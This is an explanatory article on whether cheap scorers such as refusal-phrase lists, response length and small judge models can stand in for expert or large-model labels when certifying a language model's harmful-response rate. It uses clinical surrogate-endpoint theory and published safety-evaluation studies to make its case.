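# Can cheap automatic scorers replace expensive oracles in AI safety evaluation?

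## What are cheap scorers and oracles, and what does a safety certificate claim?

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful responses. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, collects its responses and decides whether each one is harmful. Judging the responses costs more than generating them. The people and large models whose judgement evaluators trust most cost far more per response than a word count or a small classifier, so evaluators often label the responses with an inexpensive automatic rule or model and report the result as if the trusted judges had produced it. Whether that result can support a claim that the model's failures stay below a stated limit depends on what kinds of errors the inexpensive labels contain and on what else the evaluator has checked.

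### From prompts to a failure rate

*SafeStart* (2026) studies how running fewer of a language model's internal components to save computing power affects safety. Its evaluation has all the usual parts. The researchers put 472 requests to each version of a model. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that classifies text as safe or harmful, labelled each response, and a second classifier checked the first. Two people who did not know which version had written each response then labelled 587 responses and agreed on 97.3% of them.

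In *RAS* (2026), a judge model with 7 billion parameters labels each response 1 if it assists with the harmful request and 0 if it does not. The mean of these labels is the "attack success rate", the usual term when the prompts are harmful requests or attacks. The more general term is failure rate, which is the share of responses, over a stated distribution of prompts, that the evaluator's most trusted labeller would call harmful. The mean of a cheap labeller's labels equals the failure rate only if the labeller's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

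### Who or what does the labelling

The oracle is the expensive rating that the evaluator would use for every response if cost allowed. It is a reference standard, but it can be wrong.

The oracle is often a person. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. Crowd workers are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost $0.083 and a label from the language model GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001.

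A large judge model, a strong language model that the evaluator prompts to label responses, can also serve as the oracle. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score every response, including some in Chinese or mixed languages. The researchers accepted the extra cost because they considered the cheaper classifier useless for their material. They also had a person label 185 responses as a reference.

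Another candidate is a reward model, which developers train on preferences or labels to give each response a numerical score. The evaluator must then choose a cut-off to turn the score into "harmful" or "safe". Reward models need not be large. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the output of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which favours helpful answers, with that of a small judge, GPT-5-mini, which penalises refusals of harmless prompts. "Oracle" describes a role, so a model that one evaluator uses as an oracle may serve as a cheap scorer for another.

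A cheap scorer is any inexpensive automatic rule or model that rates a response. The crudest is response length. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) counts the words separated by spaces and compares the count with a harmfulness score. Refusal detection is almost as simple. The refusal classifier in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) converts the response to lower case and searches for any of ten fixed strings, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against". *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for safety testing, provides seven scorers through one interface. Two match text patterns, four run models fine-tuned for the task, and one prompts a general-purpose model with written guidelines.

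Small judge models are the cheap scorers that come closest to reading a response for its meaning, and they are already routine. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) chose four small models to test, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because deployed systems need too many verdicts too fast for the largest models to supply them. Research practice looks similar. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested a way of teaching safety between a model's initial training and its later tuning, and listed the scorer for each of their 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Grouped by task, the list comes to this:

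| What the scorer decides | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response comply with a harmful request? | HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakHub, StrongREJECT, BeaverTails, AIR-Bench | gpt-4.1-mini |
| Is the response an answer or a refusal? | WildJailbreak, DoNotAnswer, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest | gpt-4.1-mini |
| Is the response correct, truthful or better than a rival? | GSM8K, MATH-500, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval | gpt-4.1-mini |
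| Does the response match the answer key? | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag, BBH | fixed text rules |

Zhao and colleagues used one small model to produce every safety label in their main results, and compared it with three stronger judges on a sample of 500. Generating the responses for one benchmark took 10 to 30 seconds, but the safety tests could run only as fast as the judge's interface allowed, even though the judge was small.

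### What a label costs

Model providers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's strongest public model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists the open model Qwen3-32B at $0.15 and $0.60. The table assumes that for each response, a judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50, and a specialist paid at the oncologist's rate needs two minutes.

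| Labeller | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist at $500 an hour | $16.67 | $167,000 |
| Crowd worker (price for a short comment) | $0.083 | $830 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.010 | $100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.00125 | $12.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.00018 | $1.80 |

These figures are rough. If a judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the Fable price rises to almost five cents. Long inputs also add to the price. In the agent-security study, 211,386 judge responses cost about $288, or $0.0014 each, with about 7,500 input tokens per call.

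At these prices, almost anyone can afford a single evaluation with a large judge. The expense becomes serious when the oracle is a specialist, or when the evaluator repeats the test for every attack and every training checkpoint. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks rather than of harm, reports that one pass over its full set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. These two judges were right on 69.7% and 67.3% of its hard cases, compared with 57.0% for the best judge costing under $3. Training runs make millions of such calls, and the paper describes even the $45 judge as unaffordable at that volume.

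### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses and wants to show that fewer than 1% are harmful. An oracle label costs $1 and a scorer label costs one cent. This ratio of 100 to 1 is not far from that in the TikTok study, where crowd workers cost roughly 80 times as much as GPT-5.2. The scorer has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9, meaning it flags 90% of harmful responses, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. "Positive" always means harmful here. Suppose also that the model's failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit, so 100 of the responses are harmful.

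| | Oracle: harmful | Oracle: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Scorer passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ten harmful responses that the scorer passes are missed harms, or false negatives. These are the dangerous mistakes, but they barely affect the total because false alarms outnumber them by about fifty to one. The scorer flags 5.85% of the responses, nearly six times the true failure rate. It would flag 5% even if the model were perfectly safe, so only the difference of 0.85 percentage points carries information about whether this model meets its limit.

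### The certificate as a test

A safety certificate is a statistical claim, at a stated confidence, that a model's failure rate is below a stated limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets this up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate R is at or above the limit α (R ≥ α), so the model is presumed unsafe at the start. The evaluator issues the certificate if the data justify rejecting the null hypothesis in favour of R < α.

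Under this null hypothesis, a Type I error (rejecting a null hypothesis that is true) means certifying an unsafe model, and a Type II error means withholding the certificate from a safe one. "95% confidence" limits the Type I error rate, so if a model's failure rate is at or above the limit, the procedure issues a certificate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a certified model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on the share of tested models that are unsafe.

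Feng and colleagues object to the common practice of treating a judge's output as ground truth, because the bound on Type I error then depends on a judge whose errors nobody has measured. They note that even a sound test certifies a model only relative to the human labels used, so any annotator bias carries over into the certificate.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest certificate needs no cheap scorer at all. The evaluator draws n prompts at random, the oracle labels the n responses, and none turns out to be harmful. If the failure rate is p and the draws are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Under the null hypothesis for a 1% limit, p is at least 0.01, so the chance is at most 0.99^n. The evaluator needs this to be no more than 0.05:

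n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If none of 299 oracle-labelled responses is harmful, we can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. The number of harmless responses needed is roughly three divided by the limit. The exact number is 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

In the invented evaluation, 299 labels cost $299, so a cheap scorer could save little. At a limit of 0.01%, the same rule costs almost $30,000, so strict limits are one reason to want a substitute. Another is that the rule often fails models that are well within the limit. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the original 1% limit, produces 299 responses without a harm only 22% of the time, and even a model with a rate of 0.1% fails the test about one time in four.

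A plan that tolerates one harmful response needs 473 labels for the same 1% limit. The evaluator must choose that plan before labeling starts. If they start with 299 labels, find one harmful response and then extend the sample to 473, the model gets two chances to pass, and a model exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Published safety results often establish less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues used up to 300 prompts per benchmark, and one of their improved models had an attack success rate of 0.3%, or one response in 300, on AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Even if every label were correct, this result would rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%.

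The rule also holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, an early and weakly defended open model, on the same 50 harmful instructions under different attacks. The attack success rate was 24% when the attacker put a few examples of compliance before the request and 92% under AutoDAN, a method that evolves attack prompts automatically. The model's failure rate therefore depends on the attack. Likewise, a certificate for a benchmark of hand-collected requests gives no guarantee for ordinary user traffic or an attack that nobody sampled.

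### Three uses for a cheap score

Evaluators use cheap scores for three different jobs, and evidence that a scorer is good enough for one may be worth little for another.

The least demanding use of a scorer is choosing which responses the oracle should check. This only requires harm to be more common among the flagged responses than among the rest. If the developer in the invented evaluation scores every response and sends only the 585 flagged ones to the oracle, the total cost is $685 and the oracle confirms 90 of the 100 harms. Spending the same sum on oracle labels for randomly chosen responses would find about seven. But because the oracle has not checked the other 9,415 responses, the results show only that at least 0.9% of all responses are harmful and set no upper limit.

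To improve an estimate, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a small random sample that both the scorer and the oracle label. The evaluator takes the scorer's rate on all 10,000 responses and subtracts the difference between the scorer's rate and the oracle's rate in the sample. If the scorer flags 5.85% of all responses, and its rate in the sample is 4.85 percentage points higher than the oracle's, the corrected estimate is 1%. Prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods, builds on this idea. A poor scorer makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the sample is random and comes from the same responses. A certificate also requires a test that accounts for the uncertainty in the correction, and Feng and colleagues build one from estimates of TPR and FPR.

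Replacing the oracle is the cheapest use, at $100 for all 10,000 responses, but it requires by far the strongest assumptions. Because the oracle isn't used on this model's responses, the evaluator has to take the TPR and FPR from an earlier measurement and trust that they still apply. Even a small change in these rates can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the FPR on the new model is 0.04 instead of 0.05, perhaps because the model words its safe answers a little differently, and the true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit. The scorer then flags 5.72% of the responses. This is less than the 5.85% that the developer expects from a model exactly at the limit, so the unsafe model appears to meet the limit.

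## What must be true before a cheap scorer can replace the oracle?

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths or strokes can need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This early measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, and the event that matters to the patient is called the true endpoint. In a safety evaluation, the cheap score is the surrogate, the oracle's label is the true endpoint, and a switch from one model to another is the treatment.

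### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the best-known failure, which comes from cardiology. People with ventricular arrhythmias (irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers) have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed these beats well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. Testing of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, ended early. The final count was 63 deaths among patients on those drugs and 26 among patients on the matching placebo.

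Arrhythmias predicted which patients were in danger, but not how the drugs would affect that danger. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) studies when this can arise.

Fleming and DeMets list several ways a surrogate can correlate with an outcome but fail to predict a treatment's effect on it. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that does not cause the outcome. The disease may also harm patients by several routes, and the treatment may act only on the one that runs through the surrogate, or only on the ones that bypass it. They give most weight to unintended effects of the treatment that are unrelated to the disease. They still recommend surrogates for small early trials that decide which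 treatments deserve a large one. This is similar to using a cheap scorer to choose what the oracle should evaluate, which is close to the least demanding use of such a scorer.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already given the idea a strict definition. A surrogate, for him, is a measurement for which a test of "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test of "no difference" on the true endpoint. He turned this into two conditions that researchers can check against data. Write λ for the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t, S for the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and x for the treatment:

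λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition requires that, once a patient's surrogate history is known, knowing the treatment adds no information about the risk. The second only requires the surrogate to carry some information about the true endpoint. Prentice also had to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate happen to cancel out in the average risk. Correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint is usually easy to verify, but the first condition is hard to verify.

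His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard this is. Researchers wanted to compare screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the excluded cancers kill almost nobody, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. A cut-off on a harm score has the same difficulty. It must be low enough that little harm falls below it, but high enough that a flag means the same thing whichever model wrote the response.

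Prentice also defines a surrogate relative to a particular set of treatments. Blood pressure readings might be a suitable surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs but not when comparing two cholesterol drugs. He called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept, and cited a large prevention trial in which real differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

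*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes individual-level from trial-level surrogacy, which a single correlation tends to blur. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true endpoint. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint, and testing this requires many trials. The two differ sharply in operable breast cancer. Patients whose tumour disappears after drug treatment before surgery later suffer relapse or death at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. The estimate is imprecise with so few trials, but even the upper end of its confidence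 interval, 25%, is a poor basis for replacing the true endpoint.

Surrogates sometimes predict the true outcome well enough to be used in its place. For drugs given after surgery in one type of breast cancer, survival without a recurrence explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival, and Buyse and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep using this surrogate there.

### Two models and a word count

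The same split appears in a safety evaluation once it covers two models. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator uses response length as the cheap scorer and treats longer answers as more likely to be harmful. Model A is wordy and fairly safe, while model B is terse and fails five times as often. Each model gives 1,000 responses to the same prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 980, averaging 300 words | 900, averaging 100 words |
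| Harmful responses | 20, averaging 500 words | 100, averaging 300 words |
| Mean length | 304 words | 120 words |
| True failure rate | 2% | 10% |

An evaluator who ranks the two models by answer length wrongly picks model A as the more dangerous, because its answers are on average two and a half times as long as model B's. Comparing the lengths of harmful and safe answers does not reveal this error. Harmful answers are 200 words longer than safe ones within each model, and when the models are pooled, harmful answers average 333 words and safe ones 204.

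A word-count cut-off does no better. Suppose every response falls within 50 words of its group's average. An evaluator who tunes the cut-off on model A would choose about 400 words, which separates A's harmful and safe answers perfectly. The same cut-off flags none of model B's answers, so B's estimated failure rate is zero when its true rate is 10%.

Prentice's first condition identifies the fault. For a harm label, it becomes

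P(harmful | score, model) = P(harmful | score)

and here a 300-word answer is safe if A wrote it and harmful if B did. The models differ in wordiness for reasons unconnected with harm, much as the heart drugs did something besides suppressing arrhythmias. No number of extra labels from model A would reveal this.

Prentice's condition is stricter than his definition requires, though. Suppose the scorer from the invented evaluation of 10,000 responses has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 for every model. If a model's failure rate is 1%, about 15% of its flagged responses are really harmful. If the failure rate is 10%, the share is 67%, so the condition fails. The scorer still ranks the two models correctly, flagging 5.85% of responses from the safer one and 13.5% from the other, and it would flag models with equal failure rates equally often. Unless a scorer is perfect or worthless, its error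 rates and the share of its flags that are correct cannot both stay constant while the failure rate changes. An evaluator who applies one model's correction to another therefore needs to say whether they assume constant error rates or a constant share of correct flags.

### What each use requires

When the scorer labels each response harmful or safe, its flag rate is tied to the true failure rate by a short equation:

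flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate

A scorer can support a claim about the failure rate itself only if its mean error after calibration is zero over the distribution of responses that the claim covers. Individual errors do not matter here if they cancel. In the length example, the 400-word rule has a mean error of zero on model A and minus ten percentage points on model B, so calibration on A does not support a claim about B's failure rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a small oracle sample to test the scorer for remaining bias on each new system, and does not report a level when the test fails.

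A biased scorer can still be used to rank models if it preserves their order. By the equation, it does so whenever its TPR exceeds its FPR and both rates are the same for all the models. In the running example, the scorer shrinks every gap between models to 85% of its true size but reverses none of them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, reaches the same conclusion about language-model judges that compare an old and a new version of a product. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference, while a judge whose accuracy depends on the version can reverse its sign. Running more test prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

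Schultzberg studies whether an offline score predicts what users do, which is further removed from the score than an oracle's label on the same response. His main result still applies to anyone who wants a scorer to rank models. He proves that individual-level surrogacy in Prentice's sense can hold within every comparison even when the effect on the score doesn't predict the direction of the effect on the outcome, and that the reverse can also happen. The evidence therefore has to come from many past changes, each with its effect measured on both the score and the outcome. Noise in those measurements makes the relation look weaker than it is. In his illustration, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24 in the raw data. In his real data, 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, both effects were measured precisely but the relation was still weak, so his illustrative decision rule sent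 every intervention to a live test on users.

A safety screen, which lets responses through without an oracle check, needs few missed harms. False alarms cost money or annoy users but do not let harm past. A high agreement rate is no help in finding such a scorer, as three invented ones show on 10,000 responses of which 100 are harmful:

| Scorer | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Agreement with oracle | Error in failure rate |
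|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% | −1 point |
| Errors cancel | 50 of 100 | 50 of 9,900 | 99% | 0 |
| Over-cautious | 100 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 80.2% | +19.8 points |

Two of these scorers agree with the oracle equally often, but one gives the exact failure rate and the other gives a rate of zero. Neither works as a screen. The over-cautious scorer agrees with the oracle least often by far and overstates the failure rate about twentyfold, but it is the only one that passes no harmful responses.

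### Accuracy and order

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) turn this observation into theorems for one use, picking the best of several candidates. They study design search in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where the oracle is a laboratory experiment or a full training run, and a cheap predictor selects the candidate with the highest predicted value. They measure the loss from selecting this way as regret, the difference in true value between the best candidate in the pool and the one selected.

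A highly accurate predictor can still produce the worst possible regret. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a predictor scores all of them exactly right except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1.1. The predictor's R² is 0.9995, but it selects that candidate because its score is the highest. A predictor can also select correctly without being accurate. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the predictor scores them 0 and 10, its R² is −161, but it selects the better one.

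Two predictors can have the same mean squared error, yet one picks the best candidate and the other picks a worthless one. Suppose one candidate in a pool of 100 has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. A predictor that is off by 0.2 on every candidate scores the best one at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.2, so it picks the best one. A second predictor scores every candidate correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 2 and therefore picks. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04.

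Selection depends on how a predictor orders candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that a predictor's choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if it always gives the better of two candidates the higher score when their true values differ by more than ε. If its choice fell short of the best candidate by more than ε, the predictor would have put those two in the wrong order. Conversely, any such misordered pair is itself a pool of two in which the predictor chooses badly. Because the condition covers every possible pool, a predictor that fails it by misordering a few unusual pairs may still choose well in most of the pools it is actually used on.

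Their experiments suggest that accuracy is a somewhat informative but unreliable guide in practice. They trained 432 predictors on three tasks for which they knew every true value: tuning two kinds of small model, and choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. The rank correlation between R² and regret was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the tuning tasks, but only 0.33 or 0.38 on the network designs, depending on the training data. A user could not have told from R² alone how closely it tracked regret on their task.

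A weaker guarantee is enough when avoiding a candidate much worse than predicted matters more than finding the best one. Suppose oracle checks establish that a predictor overstates the true value by more than τ for at most a fraction p of candidates. If it then selects one from N random candidates, the true value of its choice is at least the predicted value minus τ, with probability at least 1 − Np. With p at 0.1% and a pool of ten, that probability is at least 99%. With a pool of 1,000, the bound falls to zero, because taking the top score favours candidates that the predictor overrates. The guarantee does not limit how much the predictor can undervalue good candidates. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this result overlaps heavily with earlier work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses past errors to calculate guaranteed bounds, and they prefer the sharper of those methods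 where its assumptions hold.

### What may count as a measurement

The most useful part of Ma and Zhao's theory for certificates is the separation principle. Cheap predictions may guide the search in any way, including the choice of what to try next and what to train on. Only oracle results may decide which candidates to rule out, when to stop and what to report.

They prove that, under that rule, every certified conclusion is correct with the stated probability for any predictor, even one designed by an adversary who knows the true values. The proof uses confidence intervals computed only from oracle results. The chance that any of these intervals misses the true value depends only on the oracle's noise, so a bad predictor can waste oracle calls but cannot raise that chance. In one of their searches, good predictions cut the number of oracle calls needed to reach a target quality from 204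 to 94. A deliberately biased predictor slowed the search for most of its length, but the oracle had still measured every configuration the search recommended. When the researchers removed the oracle check, the biased predictor predicted an objective of 0.43 for a configuration that achieved only 0.34.

They also show how counting predictions as measurements can fail. Suppose two candidates are worth 0 and 1, and the predictor swaps their values. A procedure that counts each prediction as a new measurement gets the same two wrong values every round. Its confidence intervals narrow around those values, so it always ends up certifying the worse candidate without ever calling the oracle.

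An evaluator can easily make the equivalent mistake in a safety evaluation. Suppose the scorer that passes everything labels all 10,000 responses, and the evaluator applies the zero-failure rule to those labels as if they came from the oracle. The rule gives a failure rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence, when the true rate is 1%. Feng and colleagues describe the same hazard when they object to treating a judge's output as ground truth.

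This second theorem rests on one constructed case. That case rules out a general guarantee for procedures that mix predictions with measurements, but it does not show that every such procedure fails. Ma and Zhao state explicitly that the theorem also leaves room for calibrated use. When an evaluator corrects the scorer's rate with a calibration set, the cheap scores contribute to the certificate, but the oracle labels determine the size and uncertainty of the correction.

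### From design search to safety labels

All of Ma and Zhao's experiments concern design search. None involves a harmful response, a refusal or a judge model, so their results provide little evidence about how well any safety scorer works. The theorems hold wherever their assumptions do, but some of them apply differently when the oracle returns only "harmful" or "safe".

When the oracle labels each response harmful or safe, the order criterion requires the scorer to rate every harmful response above every safe one, because any such pair differs by the full range of the scale. A suitable cut-off would then reproduce the oracle's labels without error, which is too much to expect of a cheap scorer. The criterion is more useful when the candidates are whole models and the value is the failure rate. Suppose the TPR is 0.9 for every model and the FPR varies between 4% and 5%. The flag-rate equation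 then implies that the scorer can misorder two models only if their failure rates differ by less than about 1.2 percentage points. It can therefore tell a model with a 2% failure rate from one with a 10% rate, but it can't reliably tell 0.5% from 1%.

The one-sided guarantee carries over more comfortably. If a safe response is worth 1 and a harmful one 0, overstating the value means passing a harmful response, and p is the share of all responses that are missed harms. In the running example p is 0.1%. A system that generates ten responses and shows the user the one that the scorer rates safest would then show a missed harm at most 1% of the time, provided the ten are independent draws from the distribution on which the evaluator measured p. The same figure also limits the failure rate, because every harmful response is either flagged or missed:

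failure rate ≤ flag rate + p

Here the limit is 5.95%, which is valid, but false alarms make it too loose to support a 1% certificate. On a safer model, a scorer with far fewer false alarms might flag only 0.5% of responses and miss harms in another 0.1%. The limit would then be 0.6%, and the evaluator could certify that model without correcting for false alarms. However, both p and the flag rate are estimates, so a real certificate would have to allow for the uncertainty in each.

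The theory also assumes that the oracle is exact or that its errors average out to zero. A large judge model that consistently misclassifies fictional violence as real instructions violates that assumption, and querying it repeatedly would not expose the error.

The analogy with design search needs the most care when scores guide the search. In design search, each candidate has its own value, which doesn't depend on how the search came to measure it. But a failure rate is an average over all responses, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the oracle sees. If the oracle sees only the 585 responses the scorer flagged, it finds 90 harmful ones, a rate of 15%. If it sees only the 9,415 that passed, it finds ten, or 0.1%. Both estimates are far from the true rate of 1%, even though every label comes from the oracle.

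The evaluator can fix this by sampling at random within each group and weighting each group's result by its share of all responses. On average, the flagged group contributes 0.0585 × 15.4% and the passed group 0.9415 × 0.106%, for a total of 1%. The evaluator can use the scorer to send mostly suspicious responses to the oracle, but every response must have a known, nonzero chance of being sent.

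## Do response length and refusal detection track harm?

Refusal detectors and length rules are the cheapest scorers in use, but neither measures harm. They can replace an oracle only to the extent that refusing a request or answering it briefly correlates with safety.

### How a phrase list scores a response

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful requests, to each of 82 models, which gave them about 215,000 responses to label. Their "keyword judge" counts error messages and blocks by the model's provider as refusals. It then searches the text for 30 refusal phrases, ignoring case, and counts the response as a refusal if it contains any of them. Anything shorter than 10 characters also counts as a refusal, so an empty reply cannot count as harmful. The judge labels every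 remaining response a successful attack. It costs nothing to run and always gives the same text the same label.

Refusal detection therefore labels text "harmful" by default when it contains no listed phrase. This produces false positives when a model refuses in other words, and it misses harmful answers that contain a listed phrase.

Broader phrases catch more refusals but can also mislabel more harmful answers as refusals. The list in *SLDR* (2026) has only six entries, but they include "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". Dangerous instructions containing the words "it is not difficult" would count as a refusal.

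### Trained refusal classifiers

Developers can replace the list of phrases with a classifier, a small language model trained on responses already labelled as refusals or compliance. The classifier can recognise a refusal that uses none of the stock phrases, as long as it resembles the training examples. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, names two free classifiers, built on the small models Longformer and DistilRoBERTa. It warns that both were trained on generic data and may miss how a particular application words refusals. A more flexible method is to prompt a general-purpose model to decide whether a response is a refusal.

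*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) combines a phrase list with language models to detect refusals. The list was built from each model's most frequent responses, after a manual check of which ones were refusals. It classified about 72% of the responses, and language models classified the rest.

### The JailbreakBench comparison

The best-known test of phrase matching as a harm scorer, in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared six judges on 300 prompts and responses. Of these, 200 came from attacks on several models. Three experts labelled each of the 200, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the oracle. The other 100 were harmless examples from XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent requests that look dangerous.

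| Judge | Agreement with oracle | FPR | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These rates imply that 110 of the responses were harmful and 190 were safe. Labelling every response safe would have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, which is more often than phrase matching did. But almost all of phrase matching's errors were false alarms. Used as a screen, it would have let through ten harmful responses, the same number as GPT-4, while Llama Guard would have let through 67 despite agreeing with the experts much more often.

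The mix of prompts made phrase matching look especially bad, because a helpful answer to a harmless question usually contains no refusal phrase and so gets flagged. But even if the matcher flagged all 100 harmless examples, it must also have flagged at least 22 of the 90 safe responses to attacks.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B for their benchmark partly because its weights are public and its false positive rate was fairly low. They considered a low false positive rate the conservative choice, which makes sense when claiming that an attack works. For a safety certificate, the conservative choice is a low missed-harm rate.

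### Later measurements

Most later tests have asked a narrower question, whether a detector recognises refusals as people do.

| Study | Responses | Phrase matching | Model-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) | 200, from 32 models | 77.5% accurate, finds 56% of refusals | GPT-4o: 94.0% accurate, finds 89% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) | 50, to harmful instructions | 68% accurate, finds 36% of refusals | Llama Guard: 86% accurate, finds 84% |
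| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) | 450, to XSTest prompts | 90.0% agreement | WildGuard: 96.3% agreement |

The model-based detector outperformed phrase matching in every comparison. In the two studies that broke down the errors, phrase matching rarely mistook compliance for refusal, but it missed many refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it missed 41 of 94, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A harm scorer based on the same phrase list would have counted those 41 refusals as harmful.

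Phrase matching can identify refusals accurately when they are similarly worded. In *RULE* (2025), which trains models to stop answering questions on chosen topics, a pattern rule matched human labels in over 95% of sampled cases. This result comes from one training setup, in which the rule helped shape how the model refused.

How uniformly a model words its refusals depends on how developers trained it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In the paper's new training examples, the response explains why the request is harmful. Only 0.2% of these began with a conventional refusal phrase, compared with 94% of examples generated without special steps to avoid stock refusals. A list of stock openings that recognised nearly all of the ordinary examples would therefore miss nearly all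 of the new ones.

Helm and colleagues provide the largest comparison with a judge that assesses meaning, using GPT-4o-mini to label 38,947 of their responses. The average attack success rate across models was 51.3% according to the phrase list and 22.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. The average absolute gap per model was 28.8 points, almost the same as the difference between the two averages, so the list must have given the higher figure for nearly every model. If GPT-4o-mini is taken as the oracle, the list's FPR was at least 37%.

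Yet the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. For roughly bell-shaped data, that means the methods order about one pair of models in six differently. That agreement is enough to sort 79 models roughly, but not to decide which of two similar models is safer.

Phrase matching was less reliable for measuring the effect of a defence. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that shows the model an example of a refused request before the real one. They compared two ways of choosing the example, which were to borrow the one that worked best on a model with similar behaviour or to borrow one from a model by the same provider. When the phrase list scored the responses, the first method reduced attack success by 4.1 percentage points more than the second. When GPT-4o-mini scored them, the advantage was only 0.9 points.

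One likely reason is that the example also teaches the model how to word a refusal. Results on harmless prompts fit this explanation. Before the defence, the phrase list detected fewer refusals than GPT-4o-mini, giving compliance rates of 73% and 68% respectively. After the defence, it detected more, giving rates of 41% and 47%. As with the heart drugs, the surrogate can improve for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

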